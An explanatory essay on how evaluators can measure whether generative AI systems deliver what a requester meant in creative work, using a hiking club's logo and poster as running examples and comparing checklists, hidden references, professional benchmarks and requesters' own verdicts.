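# Measuring whether generative systems deliver what people meant in creative work

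## What it means to deliver what someone meant

Generative AI systems produce images, web pages, videos and prose from requests in ordinary language. Intent fulfilment is the degree to which the result matches the requester's intent, meaning what they want it to be or do, including anything they have left unsaid or have yet to decide. Many tasks used to evaluate AI systems have an answer key, such as a sum or a program that must pass its tests, but creative work does not, so evaluators have to look for other evidence.

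The secretary of a hiking club asks an image generator for "a simple logo for our hiking club, with a hill or a mountain in it", and gets three back. The first is a finely shaded snowy peak inside a round badge, the second is a ridge drawn as a single angular line above the club's initials, and the third is two small figures on a low, rounded hill, all in one colour. All three are good enough for a designer to deliver. The secretary wanted the third, for reasons she left out of her request. Her club walks easy paths on Sundays, and it is short of members because people in the town assume that hiking is for athletes. The logo also has to go on caps, which a local shop embroiders in a single colour of thread.

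Suppose also that a panel of designers rates the badge the best piece of work and the ridge wins an online poll. Five questions about the same three logos then have different answers.

| What the evaluator measures | Question | Who can answer it | Which logo comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the request | Does it contain what the words ask for? | Anyone who reads the request | All three tie |
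| Intent fulfilment | Is it what she wanted it to be and do? | The secretary | The walkers |
| General quality | Is it well made, as logos go? | Experienced designers | The badge |
| Popularity | Which one do most people choose? | A large sample of people | The ridge |
| Satisfaction | Is she glad of it afterwards? | The secretary, some weeks later | Depends on which one she received, and how |

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates instructions from expressed intentions in much this way, and treats preferences, interests and values as other things an AI system might follow. He warns against literal obedience with the example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The badge is a milder case, since nothing the secretary said rules it out. To work out the intention behind an instruction, a system needs knowledge from outside the request, such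 as the fact that clubs put their logos on caps. Gabriel adds that intentions can be misinformed. The secretary might have asked for the shaded badge without knowing that a single thread cannot show shading. Her intent includes what the logo has to do, so a badge that becomes a blot on a cap fails part of that intent, even if she liked it on screen. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, rarely deals explicitly with the difference between values and preferences.

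Quality and intent can also differ because judging something as an example of its kind is different from deciding whether to use it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes "goodness-of-a-kind" preferences from all-things-considered ones. The designers who ranked the badge first were judging it as a logo, and they may have been right, but the secretary was deciding what to put on her club's caps. Questionnaires for professional raters tend to measure the designers' sort of judgement. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 creative professionals how faithful an output was to its prompt, how well it would function in the context of the prompt and campaign, and how visually interesting, cohesive and polished it was. A rater can answer all three questions without ever having met the person behind the prompt. The question about function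 is closest to intent because it concerns purpose, but the rater must still guess any purpose the prompt leaves out.

Popularity can be evidence of intent when the client's purpose is to please a particular public. The secretary wants to attract townspeople who think that hiking is not for them, so their reactions are much better evidence of whether the logo works than those of a general online panel. Satisfaction is also unreliable evidence. If the generator had returned only the badge, she might have been delighted and never learned what she missed. She might also receive the walkers and be dissatisfied because of the price.

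### Whose verdict counts

When several radiologists label a scan for a fracture, the evaluator can treat their disagreements as errors around one right answer and combine the labels to get closer to it. Hopkins and colleagues argue that creative evaluation has no such ground truth, because experts who differ over mood or aesthetic direction have not misread anything. That argument is persuasive when experts judge for themselves, but it needs narrowing when there is a client. It is a fact that the secretary wants the logo on caps, and an evaluator can be wrong about it. The evaluator has no way to look up such facts without her, and she may not have made up her mind about some of them.

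Courts have had to decide how much authority a client has to reject commissioned work. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (Michigan Supreme Court, 1878), Gibson had persuaded Cranage to order an enlarged portrait of Cranage's dead daughter, copied from a small photograph, on the understanding that Cranage would have to be satisfied with it. Cranage rejected the portrait without clearly explaining what was wrong, then refused to look at an altered version until the trial. The judges allowed that the picture might be excellent and that Cranage perhaps should have accepted it, but held that he was "the only person who had the right to decide this question". The ruling rests on the contract and settles who had the right to decide, but not whether he decided with care.

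The California Supreme Court set out the limits of the client's authority in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a dispute over land for a shopping centre. If a contract calls for satisfaction with commercial quality or mechanical fitness, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. On matters of taste or judgement, the client's own verdict stands if it is honest and concerns the work, so a client cannot reject the work merely because they have tired of the deal. An evaluator can use almost the same division. Any embroiderer can test whether one thread will reproduce a club's logo and can overrule the club secretary on that question, but the secretary decides whether the logo's two figures look welcoming enough for her club. If she rejects the logo because the club has run out of money, the evaluator learns nothing about the logo.

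The legal question rests on what philosophers call the problem of taste. Feelings about beauty differ and none is false, yet some judgements of art seem plainly better than others. The classical treatment is Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Its best-known line, "Beauty is no quality in things themselves", is often quoted without its context, as in the epigraph to *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), a study of designers' preferences. Hume is there reporting the view of "a species of philosophy", on which every feeling is right and people should rest content with their own. He then objects that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks John Ogilby level with Milton, any more than someone who thinks a molehill as high as Tenerife. He keeps the idea that beauty belongs to feeling, but holds that certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce the feeling, and that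 practised, unprejudiced judges notice them where others do not. His standard is the joint verdict of such judges. It does not settle every difference. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty, and Hume calls such preferences innocent and says that no standard can decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* accordingly counts him as neither a relativist nor a realist about value, though scholars still dispute whether his true judges could ever disagree.

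The choice among the three logos looks like one of Hume's innocent differences. Expert judges could reject a fourth logo that misspelt the club's name, but they have no standing to choose between the badge and the walkers for the secretary. They would probably not agree among themselves either, since pairs of designers in Peng and colleagues' study picked the same screen only 62% of the time. Experts can still help, though. Hume thinks critics should judge a work by its fitness for its purpose and must put themselves in the position of its intended audience, so a designer who knows about the Sunday walks and the caps can give a far better second opinion than one who has seen only the request.

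### Tools for asking, comparing and scoring

Like most creative requests, the secretary's was underspecified, meaning that several clearly different results would satisfy it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a family having breakfast. The request leaves open both the food and the wood of the table, and if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Such vagueness is not a failing in the person asking. In the passages of Wittgenstein that Shawver annotates in *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, someone in a city square points and says "Stand roughly there", which is a usable instruction even though it sets no exact boundary. Wittgenstein then asks what it is to know something without being able to say it, and suggests that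 people express such knowledge through examples, by accepting some cases and rejecting others. Similarly, a client may recognise the logo she wants even if she cannot define it.

In pairwise comparison, a person sees two results side by side and picks the better one, which is often far easier than giving calibrated scores (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The answer depends on who picks and what the evaluator asks. Asking strangers which result they prefer measures popularity, while asking the person who made the request which result is closer to what they wanted gives evidence about intent.

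To turn many such choices into one score per item, evaluators commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each item has a score *s*, and the probability that A wins against B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

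If the badge has a score of 1.5 and the ridge 0.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, the badge should win about 73 comparisons in 100. In practice, the evaluator starts with the choices, and software searches for the scores that make those choices most probable.

Adding 10 to every Bradley–Terry score changes none of the predictions, so the scores don't show whether anything on the list is good enough. If the generator had produced only the badge and the ridge, neither of which the secretary wanted, one of them would still have ranked first.

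The model also assumes that a single ranking underlies the choices, and pooling several people's choices can break that assumption even when each person is consistent. Suppose the three members of a club committee rank three logos. Ann ranks the badge first, then the ridge, then the walkers. Ben ranks the ridge first, then the walkers, then the badge. Cath ranks the walkers first, then the badge, then the ridge. By two votes to one, the badge beats the ridge, the ridge beats the walkers, and the walkers beat the badge. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three logos the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, not the actual two to one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model to data like these yields the nearest probabilities the model can express, so an evaluator gets scores whether or not the assumption holds and has to check them against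 the raw choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions and notes that practice often violates them, so it is worth recording who made each choice.

A reward model extends the same idea to results that nobody has compared. It is a neural network trained on human preferences to score a result for a given request, and developers use the score to rank outputs or to train a generator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the reward model's training amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. It advises evaluators to test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training, and not to treat its raw score as an absolute measure of value. Most reward models for images learn from many people's choices at once, so one of them might well favour the ridge.

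Evaluators also use language models, including ones that accept images, to answer written questions about a result. M R and colleagues give their model judge a yes-or-no question for each detail of the intended picture, such as "Is the car red?". The judge checks the written prompt that goes to the image generator, so a detail that passes may still be missing from the picture. These checks require someone to have written down the intent first. A model judge given only the secretary's request and the question "Which logo is better?" has no information about the caps or the Sunday walks, so its answer can at best track general quality or popularity.

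A simulated user is a language model that plays the person who made the request. It usually has access to a hidden reference, which is a target image, text or description that stands in for the intent. In the set-up of M R and colleagues, the simulated user has the full description of the intended picture and is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks. A simulated secretary would mention the caps only if the assistant asked where the logo was going to appear. This makes it practical to run thousands of practice conversations, but it also replaces a client like Cranage, who could not explain his objections, with one whose wishes are complete, fixed and already in words. M R and colleagues also tested their assistant in 456 sessions with 76 people, who wrote their own requests and decided when to stop answering. Those people were trying to match reference images, though, so they too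 began with a finished target.

### The order of work

An evaluator of the logo generator would first decide whether to compare each logo with a target picture, a written brief, the secretary's own verdict, or some mixture of these. The evaluator would then make a dated record of what the secretary wants before she sees any results, because seeing three finished logos will colour her account of what she had in mind and may change what she wants. Where she can't put what she wants into words, her choices between examples can fill in part of the record. The evaluator can then use the record to judge whether the system asked her any useful questions and whether it stopped in time.

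The secretary and the designers then judge the finished logos, and their verdicts go in separate files. How much people disagree limits how well any automatic score could predict their verdicts, so it makes sense to measure the disagreement before relying on a reward model or a model judge. Training a generator against such a score should come last, and even then the evaluator needs fresh verdicts from clients, because the score can keep rising while the logos get no closer to what anyone meant.

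## Choosing what to measure the result against

An evaluator can check a generated poster against the words of the request, compare it with a hidden reference prepared before the test or with the work a professional delivered for the same brief, or ask the person who requested it for a verdict. Each of these four standards generally costs more than the one before it and captures more of what the person meant, though even the expensive ones miss things.

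### The stated request

The hiking club's secretary now asks for a poster: "A poster for our beginners' walk on 14 June. People walking on a green hill, and some empty space at the bottom for a map." An early way to compare a picture with such a request was to have CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, give a single score for how well the two match. The score doesn't show what is missing, and CLIP often treats a sentence as a bag of words, with little regard for their order. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "the horse is eating the grass", which CLIP can hardly distinguish from "the grass is eating the horse".

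*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a picture with a list of questions instead of only a single number. A language model reads the request and writes the questions, together with the expected answers. A vision-language model, which takes in a picture and text together and replies in text, then answers each question from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. If the model answers "no" to "Does the poster give the date as 14 June?", the evaluator knows that the date is what went wrong.

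The evaluation depends heavily on how the language model splits the request into questions. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found that automatically written questions often repeated one another, combined several claims, or stopped making sense once an earlier answer was "no". In their method, each question tests a single claim, and the dependencies between questions are recorded. "Is the hill green?" depends on "Is there a hill?", so if the poster has no hill, both checks fail. Without that rule, the evaluator would ask a model about the colour of a missing hill, and the model might well answer "yes".

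Lin and colleagues' VQAScore instead uses a single question, whether the picture shows the whole request, and takes the probability that the model gives to the answer "yes" as the score. This keeps relations, such as who is eating what, that are easy to lose when a request is split into parts. It also gives a graded score, but it doesn't show which part of the request failed. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, return to separate questions with a measure called Soft-TIFA, which keeps the model's probability for each answer instead of rounding it to yes or no. They also show that the automatic checker in the original GenEval, a popular test of image generators, agreed well with people's judgments when it came out but diverged far from them as generators improved. Evaluators therefore have to revalidate a checker against human answers when the generators change.

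These methods usually count every question equally. M R and colleagues attach to each detail a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much it is expected to affect the result, and a check that equals 1 if the detail is present and 0 if it is absent. The score is then

score = Σ(w × check) / Σw

The secretary's brief splits into six checks. Suppose she sets the weights herself and the generator returns two posters. Poster A gives the date as 14 July, and poster B has a brown hill.

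| Check | Weight | Poster A | Poster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are people walking? | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a hill? | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the hill green? | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it say that this is a beginners' walk? | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it give the date as 14 June? | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is there empty space at the bottom? | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 4.0. Poster A fails the date check, which has a weight of 1.0, and scores 3.0/4.0 = 0.75. Poster B fails only a check with a weight of 0.2 and scores 3.8/4.0 = 0.95. With equal weights, both posters would score 0.83 because each passes five of the six checks, even though failing the date check makes poster A unusable.

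In M R and colleagues' data, where a language model sets the weights, weighted and unweighted scores correlate at 0.985 or above and rank every evaluation identically. An evaluator comparing two systems by their average scores over many requests can therefore probably leave the weights out. The weights matter when judging whether a particular poster is acceptable, but even then, an attractive hill and plenty of space for the map can partly make up for a wrong date that sends people out a month late. It is safer to name a few checks as essential, fail any result that misses one, and use the weighted score only to compare the results that pass.

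The answering model also makes mistakes. If it answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six right with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. Roughly one flawless poster in four would then be wrongly marked down. Over hundreds of posters, such errors add noise to a comparison without necessarily reversing it, but a person should check any single failure before acting on it.

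Suppose poster C shows four lean runners with trekking poles charging up a steep green hill under the words "Beginners' walk, 14 June", with a blank strip at the bottom. It passes all six checks and scores 1.0. The secretary wants to reach townspeople who think hiking is for athletes, and poster C would reinforce that belief. She could add a seventh check, "Do the walkers look like ordinary people out for a stroll?", but she would probably think of it only after seeing the runners. A checklist made from the request covers only what the request says, and the secretary left out her main purpose because it was obvious to her.

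Within that limit, the method is quick and inexpensive, and an evaluator can audit it question by question. It suits requests that consist mostly of visible details, such as product pictures with set colours and objects, and it makes a good first filter before more expensive human review. A high score means only that the output includes everything the person wrote in the request, and evaluators should report it that way.

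### A hidden reference

To test for things the request leaves out, the evaluator needs a record of them that the system cannot see. M R and colleagues start with a very detailed description of an image and remove some of its details, with important ones more likely to be removed. A language model rewrites what remains as a natural request. The removed details are the hidden reference, and the score uses the same formula as before, summed over only these details.

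In the poster example, the evaluator might remove the date (weight 1.0) and the space for the map (weight 0.3) from the brief. An assistant that asks about the date but never learns about the map recovers 1.0/1.3, or 77%, of the missing weight. Details already in the request no longer count toward the score, so it measures how much the assistant found out or guessed well. For this reason, studies of clarifying questions tend to use this kind of reference.

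The reference can also be a picture. A person or a simulated user tries to get the generator to reproduce it, and the evaluator measures how close the result comes. Comparing the two pixel by pixel works badly, since moving a figure slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels and hardly matters to anyone looking at it. Most current measures therefore start from an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, arranged so that similar images get similar lists. A standard way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

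cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the target is (3, 4), one result is (4, 3) and another is (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The first result's cosine with the target is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the second's is 15/25 = 0.60, so the first is closer. These values can't be compared across networks, because 0.80 may indicate a near-copy under one embedding and a vague resemblance under another. To interpret the scale, an evaluator can compute the cosine for a few pairs that people consider interchangeable and a few that they consider plainly different.

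Embeddings from different networks capture different kinds of similarity. CLIP was trained on captioned images, so its embeddings mostly capture what a caption would mention. DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) was trained on images without any text and tends to capture more of the shapes and parts of objects. For *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues showed people a reference image and two variants, asked which variant was more similar, and adjusted a combination of existing embeddings so that its distances matched the answers. DreamSim's distances reflect layout, pose and content together. Of the three, it has the best claim to measure similarity as people see it, because it was trained on their judgements.

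*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* (Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four such measures agree with the judgment of people trying to reproduce a target image. Twenty participants were each given ten target images and ten attempts at every one, and they ranked their attempts by likeness to the target. The researchers compared these rankings with those of the measures using the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 is conventionally poor. An older perceptual measure built on neural-network features scored 0.686, two versions of CLIP scored 0.620 and 0.527, with the larger version doing worse, and a simple image fingerprint scored 0.250. Each figure rests on a different group of five participants, so the order of the top three could easily change with other people, but the gap between them and the fingerprint looks solid.

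In the same experiment, the similarity scores levelled off at around the seventh attempt. Yet Trinh and colleagues found that 65 of people's 150 first-place choices fell on the last two attempts, where an even spread would have put 30. People may have favoured their latest work, and the researchers allow for some bias of this sort. People may also have been fixing things they could see but the measures did not capture. Either way, similarity scores seem good enough to separate a close result from a distant one, but a poor guide to which of two close results the person would keep.

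With a fixed target, the evaluator can run the same test on every new system overnight, without finding a client, and everyone can see what counts as success. But the target turns every feature of one picture into a requirement. If the target poster has its hill on the left, a poster with the hill on the right loses points, although the secretary would never have noticed. A worse problem is that the score can miss errors that matter. Changing "14 June" to "14 July" alters a handful of pixels and may barely change the embedding, but it ruins the poster. Both problems arise because a similarity measure doesn't take into account what matters to the client. Evaluators can partly address this by preparing several targets that the client would accept equally and scoring each result against the nearest, or by using a short list of essential checks alongside the similarity score.

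Hidden references are less suited to wishes that the client has not yet formed. A simulated client who can consult a finished picture has an answer to every question, whereas the secretary might say that she had not thought about it and would like to see some options. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) report that choosing between pictures helped people discover preferences they could not put into words at the start. A test with a hidden target cannot reward a system for helping people do this, and might penalise it for leading them to something better than the target. Hidden references are therefore the right standard when a definite target exists, as in restoring a damaged picture or matching a house style. They are also a useful simplification for comparing ways of drawing out information, as long as someone later repeats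 the comparison with people who have wishes of their own.

### A professional's finished work

Clients usually judge delivered work by whether it is as good as they could reasonably expect from a professional, not by whether it matches a finished picture in their heads. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to AI agents, systems that carry out a whole project on a computer by themselves. It collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video, audio and graphic design. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's delivered work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

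The agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators then independently compare the AI's work with the professional's against the brief. Each chooses one of three verdicts and gives a written reason, and the majority decides. The lowest verdict means the AI's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's, or is so much poorer that a reasonable client would not accept it. The middle verdict means it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The highest means it is also better overall. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get one of the top two verdicts.

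Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a detailed rubric for each project and found it often insufficient, especially for design, where work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. This is the same problem as poster C's, in a commercial setting. Comparing the whole deliverable with a professional's partly avoids it, because the professional's version reflects many standards that nobody wrote down, such as how finished a drawing should look or how smoothly an advertisement should move. An agent doesn't have to copy that version, as it would a target picture, and can pass by solving the brief in a completely different way.

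The best agent at the launch in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3% by November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better models explain only part of the rise to 15.8%, since the July runs also gave agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work before delivery. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to hand projects to an agent, but someone comparing two models has to give both the same setup.

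Early failures on the index, such as empty files, were often too basic to show whether agents had understood what clients meant. Among the AI deliverables of 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that 17.6% had corrupted files, 35.7% were incomplete and 45.6% were of poor quality, with some having more than one of these problems. One video ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. At 2.5%, the index therefore mostly measured whether agents could finish the job. At 41.3%, many more deliverables must be complete and competent, so the verdicts should depend more on whether the work suits the brief. Evaluators are also most likely to disagree about those verdicts.

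The index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this offers little reassurance on this point, because agreement would be high even by chance when nearly every project fails. If two people each passed 2.5% of projects at random, they would both reject 0.975² of them and both accept 0.025², and so agree on about 95%. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expect agreement to fall as the AI work gets more complex. In a second test, evaluators compared two AI deliverables and chose one or called a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and directly contradicted each other only 5.9% of the time. That test also orders its criteria sensibly, with evaluators first considering which deliverable is closer to something a client would accept, and deciding on overall quality only if both would be accepted.

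The real client takes no part in the index. The freelancer who did the work supplies the brief, the freelancer's version is the standard for comparison, and trained evaluators imagine how a reasonable client would react. Mazeika and colleagues chose that viewpoint to keep the evaluators' own tastes out of the result. It resembles the test that *Mattei v. Hopper* reserves for commercial quality and mechanical fitness, but the index applies it to taste as well. A reasonable client might accept the snowy badge for the hiking club even though it is not the logo the secretary meant. The index also leaves out projects that require interaction with the client, so an agent gets no credit for asking a good question. The briefs have already been reviewed for completeness, and few clients' first messages would pass that review.

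The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge as a possible replacement for human evaluators. The judge opens both deliverables in the proper applications, and the Center tuned it on earlier models until it passed about as much of their work as people did, roughly 3%. On two newer models, it passed 17.9% and 18.8% of the work, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost as people did, so it can track which system is ahead, but its pass rates overstated the newer models' success two- to threefold. One of the projects shows how this can happen. For a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive rendering made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the rendering was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to discover this.

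Professional work is the right standard when the brief is fairly complete, competent people would broadly agree on what is acceptable, and the evaluator wants to know whether AI could replace work people would otherwise buy. Buying or commissioning the human version is expensive, and evaluation is slow. Even in 2025, when many deliverables could be rejected at a glance, evaluating one took 11.4 minutes on average. A mediocre professional also sets a low bar, so it helps to have a second professional review the reference before using it.

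### The requester's own verdict

Only the person who asked can report their whole intent, including the parts they discovered along the way. Wen and colleagues used both hidden references and people's own judgments to test a system that shows people sets of pictures and refines the request according to their choices. On two collections of design tasks with a fixed intent, the system came closer to the intent than ordinary prompting did. In a second study, 128 people brought their own creative tasks and judged how well the images matched what they wanted. Perceived match was 19.8% higher with the system than when people wrote the prompts by hand. The second study is more persuasive because it tested real wishes, which are vaguer than a benchmark's and could easily have contradicted the first result.

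Organisations can be requesters too. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on jobs its own staff do regularly, including graphic design, and judges the results by the standard it expects of employees. Its evaluators know what a chart is for and who will read it, because they would have to publish it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models scored 65% on average against the group's rubric. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer ones from the same two developers, and none met the employee standard. An employer may have no use for work that scores 65%, for much the same reason that the secretary has no use for a poster that is right about everything except the date.

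A requester's verdict is incomplete, and the other standards can supplement it. The person who commissioned the bathroom might have been delighted with the rendering, and a requester who has seen only one or two results may not know that better ones are possible. Verdicts from different requesters are also hard to combine. If one system served people with simple wishes and another served perfectionists, the first would look better regardless of its quality. A fair comparison has the same person judge both systems' results for the same request, without knowing which system made which, or assigns people to systems at random.

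This standard should be the deciding one for anything personal or meant to carry someone's own voice, such as a logo, a speech or an illustration for a family book. The other standards should serve as checks on it.

 The same goes for work whose direction emerges only in the making, with the difference that one verdict at the end is too few.

### Matching the standard to the task

Most evaluations need more than one standard, and it is better to report how the result did on each than to average them, because their disagreements are informative. If a result passes every check but the requester rejects it, the brief probably left something out, and the evaluator should ask her what. If she accepts a result that fails a check, either she doesn't care about what the check measured or she has overlooked a fault, and the evaluator can find out which by showing her the failure. A result that beats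 the professional's version but still displeases her may well be good work for another client.

| Kind of task | Main standard | Who or what judges | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large batches of pictures with listed contents | Stated request, as weighted yes/no checks | A vision-language model | Essential checks that no other score can offset; a human sample |
| Testing whether an assistant finds out what a request left unsaid | Hidden written reference | A model that checks for each withheld detail | A repeat with people who bring their own wishes |
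| Restoring an image or matching an existing style | Hidden target image | A similarity measure for rough sorting, then a person | Checks on small details that matter, such as lettering |
| A complete commission with a clear brief, such as an advertisement or a floor plan | A professional's finished work | Several trained evaluators, as reasonable clients | Inspection of the working files; the real client's verdict where possible |
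| A logo, a personal illustration or a speech | The requester's own verdict | The requester | An expert's check of technical fitness |
| A story or design that takes shape during the work | The requester's own verdict, at several points | The requester | A dated record of what they wanted at each point |

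## Recording what a person wants as it changes during the work

The secretary judges a finished picture by what she wants at that moment, and seeing drafts can change what she wants. If she ends up pleased, the system may have given her what she had in mind, helped her find something better, or produced so many near misses that she settled for one. Her satisfaction score could be the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, an evaluator needs a record of what she wanted before seeing any drafts, and of how and why it changed.

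### How wants form during the work

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often build their preferences while answering a question about them. In a study that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. They also named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

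Part of the explanation is anchoring. People setting a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards imprecisely, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with tighter controls, but got the same reversals. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Reversals also fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two instead of money. Clients of creative work get little such feedback, so the way an evaluator asks may well affect their answers. A client might choose the first of two drafts but give the second a higher rating. Evaluators therefore need to ask in the same form before and after the work, because switching forms could make it look as if the client's preference had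 changed.

Designers routinely form new wants as they work. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, called design a "reflective conversation" with materials. A designer draws something, notices an unexpected problem or possibility, and lets it guide her next move. In *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*, Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026) apply Schön's phrase to work with image generators.

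In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) recorded nine experienced industrial designers thinking aloud for two and a half hours as they designed a litter system for Dutch trains. Each designer interpreted the assignment differently and kept adjusting that interpretation. In the 26th minute, one thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then asked about the train's toilets and was shocked to learn that they were already holes above the track. He added changing this to his goals, began sketching a container that would suck in and compress litter, and asked to discuss his new interpretation with the railway. Judges gave his design the highest mark for creativity. Another designer considered building the bin into a seat but later dropped the idea "because of time pressure".

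Dorst and Cross conclude that designers develop the problem and the solution together, with each changing the other. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports regular episodes of this in a design team working outside the laboratory. Something similar happened in the videos analysed in *Vibe coding* (2025), which show people programming by chatting with an AI model. Their ideas always grew beyond the first vision, and one creator got ideas for later versions from code that didn't do what she intended.

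Both train designers changed what they were trying to make, one because he had found a new goal and the other because he was running out of time. An evaluator who had only the original assignment and the finished designs could not tell which reason lay behind each change.

### Getting a picture into words

Most image generators take instructions in words, which is awkward for someone who thinks in pictures. For *We Are Visual Thinkers, Not Verbal Thinkers!* (2024), Park, Eirich and colleagues interviewed 16 designers at a car company in late 2023. Nine stressed their reliance on visual thinking, and seven said they struggled to write effective prompts. "There is a medium of language between me and the AI," one explained. Some found a picture close to what they wanted, had software describe it, and used the description as a prompt. Another way around the problem is to let people choose between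 pictures, as the system that Wen and colleagues tested does.

Even with newer tools, people learn largely by trial and error. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight artists and hobbyists. One, who made posters for his coffee shop, called his method "all try and fail". The researchers then gave 17 other people simple explanations of how image generators work. Many preferred to experiment even when they found the explanations helpful, because they felt guidance could limit their creativity. A long series of prompts may therefore mean that someone is stuck or that they are enjoying the search.

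Cavallin and Spagnol (2026), in *When Designers Sweat*, tried to identify designers who were stuck. They gave 16 professional designers an hour to design an immersion blender with AI tools of their choice, and three design professors rated the results out of 5. Designers who got into four or more loops of rewording a prompt for an image averaged 3.1, while those with at most one averaged about 4. The sample is small, and a poor tool could cause both the loops and the low marks. The designer with the lowest mark was using a free generator that couldn't keep the blender consistent between pictures. Avoiding loops didn't guarantee a good design, since the four designers with none scored from 3.2 to 5.0.

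People also differ in how definite their ideas are at the start. In *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (2026), a trial of a camera that alters photographs with AI, people's expectations of the picture affected whether they found the AI helpful or disruptive. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) argues that tools for refining prompts generally work only for people who start with a concrete direction. Evaluators should therefore note at the outset how definite each person's idea is, because an unrequested feature that spoils the picture for someone with a clear plan may be what someone without one is looking for.

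Another approach is to show people what the system has inferred they want, so that they can correct it. *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reads a short brief and some reference pictures and infers a list of design decisions in ten categories, including mood, function, art style, colours and composition. It links the decisions with reasons, such as that a bright blue background suits a cartoon style. Each decision appears on a card that the user can edit, delete or lock. If ToMigo inferred snowy peaks from the secretary's reference photographs, she could delete them before they appeared on her poster.

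In the first study of ToMigo, people described 280 usable design ideas and listed the key features of each before they saw any output. They rated how well the system's list of decisions matched their vision at an average of 4.22 out of 5. But pictures made from the list scored no better than pictures made directly from the brief (3.98 and 4.02, which are statistically equivalent).

In the second study, 31 people spent up to 15 minutes on their own designs, using either ToMigo or an ordinary chat interface. ToMigo scored significantly higher on the questions about knowing which steps lead to the design. For instance, its users agreed more strongly that the system helped them work out how to get the best result (3.88 against 3.07). Differences on the questionnaire's other scales, including developing and communicating intentions, were not statistically significant. Users were more favourable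 in the interviews, where several said the cards and questions had drawn their attention to things they would not have thought to mention, such as textures. A few found the number of cards overwhelming.

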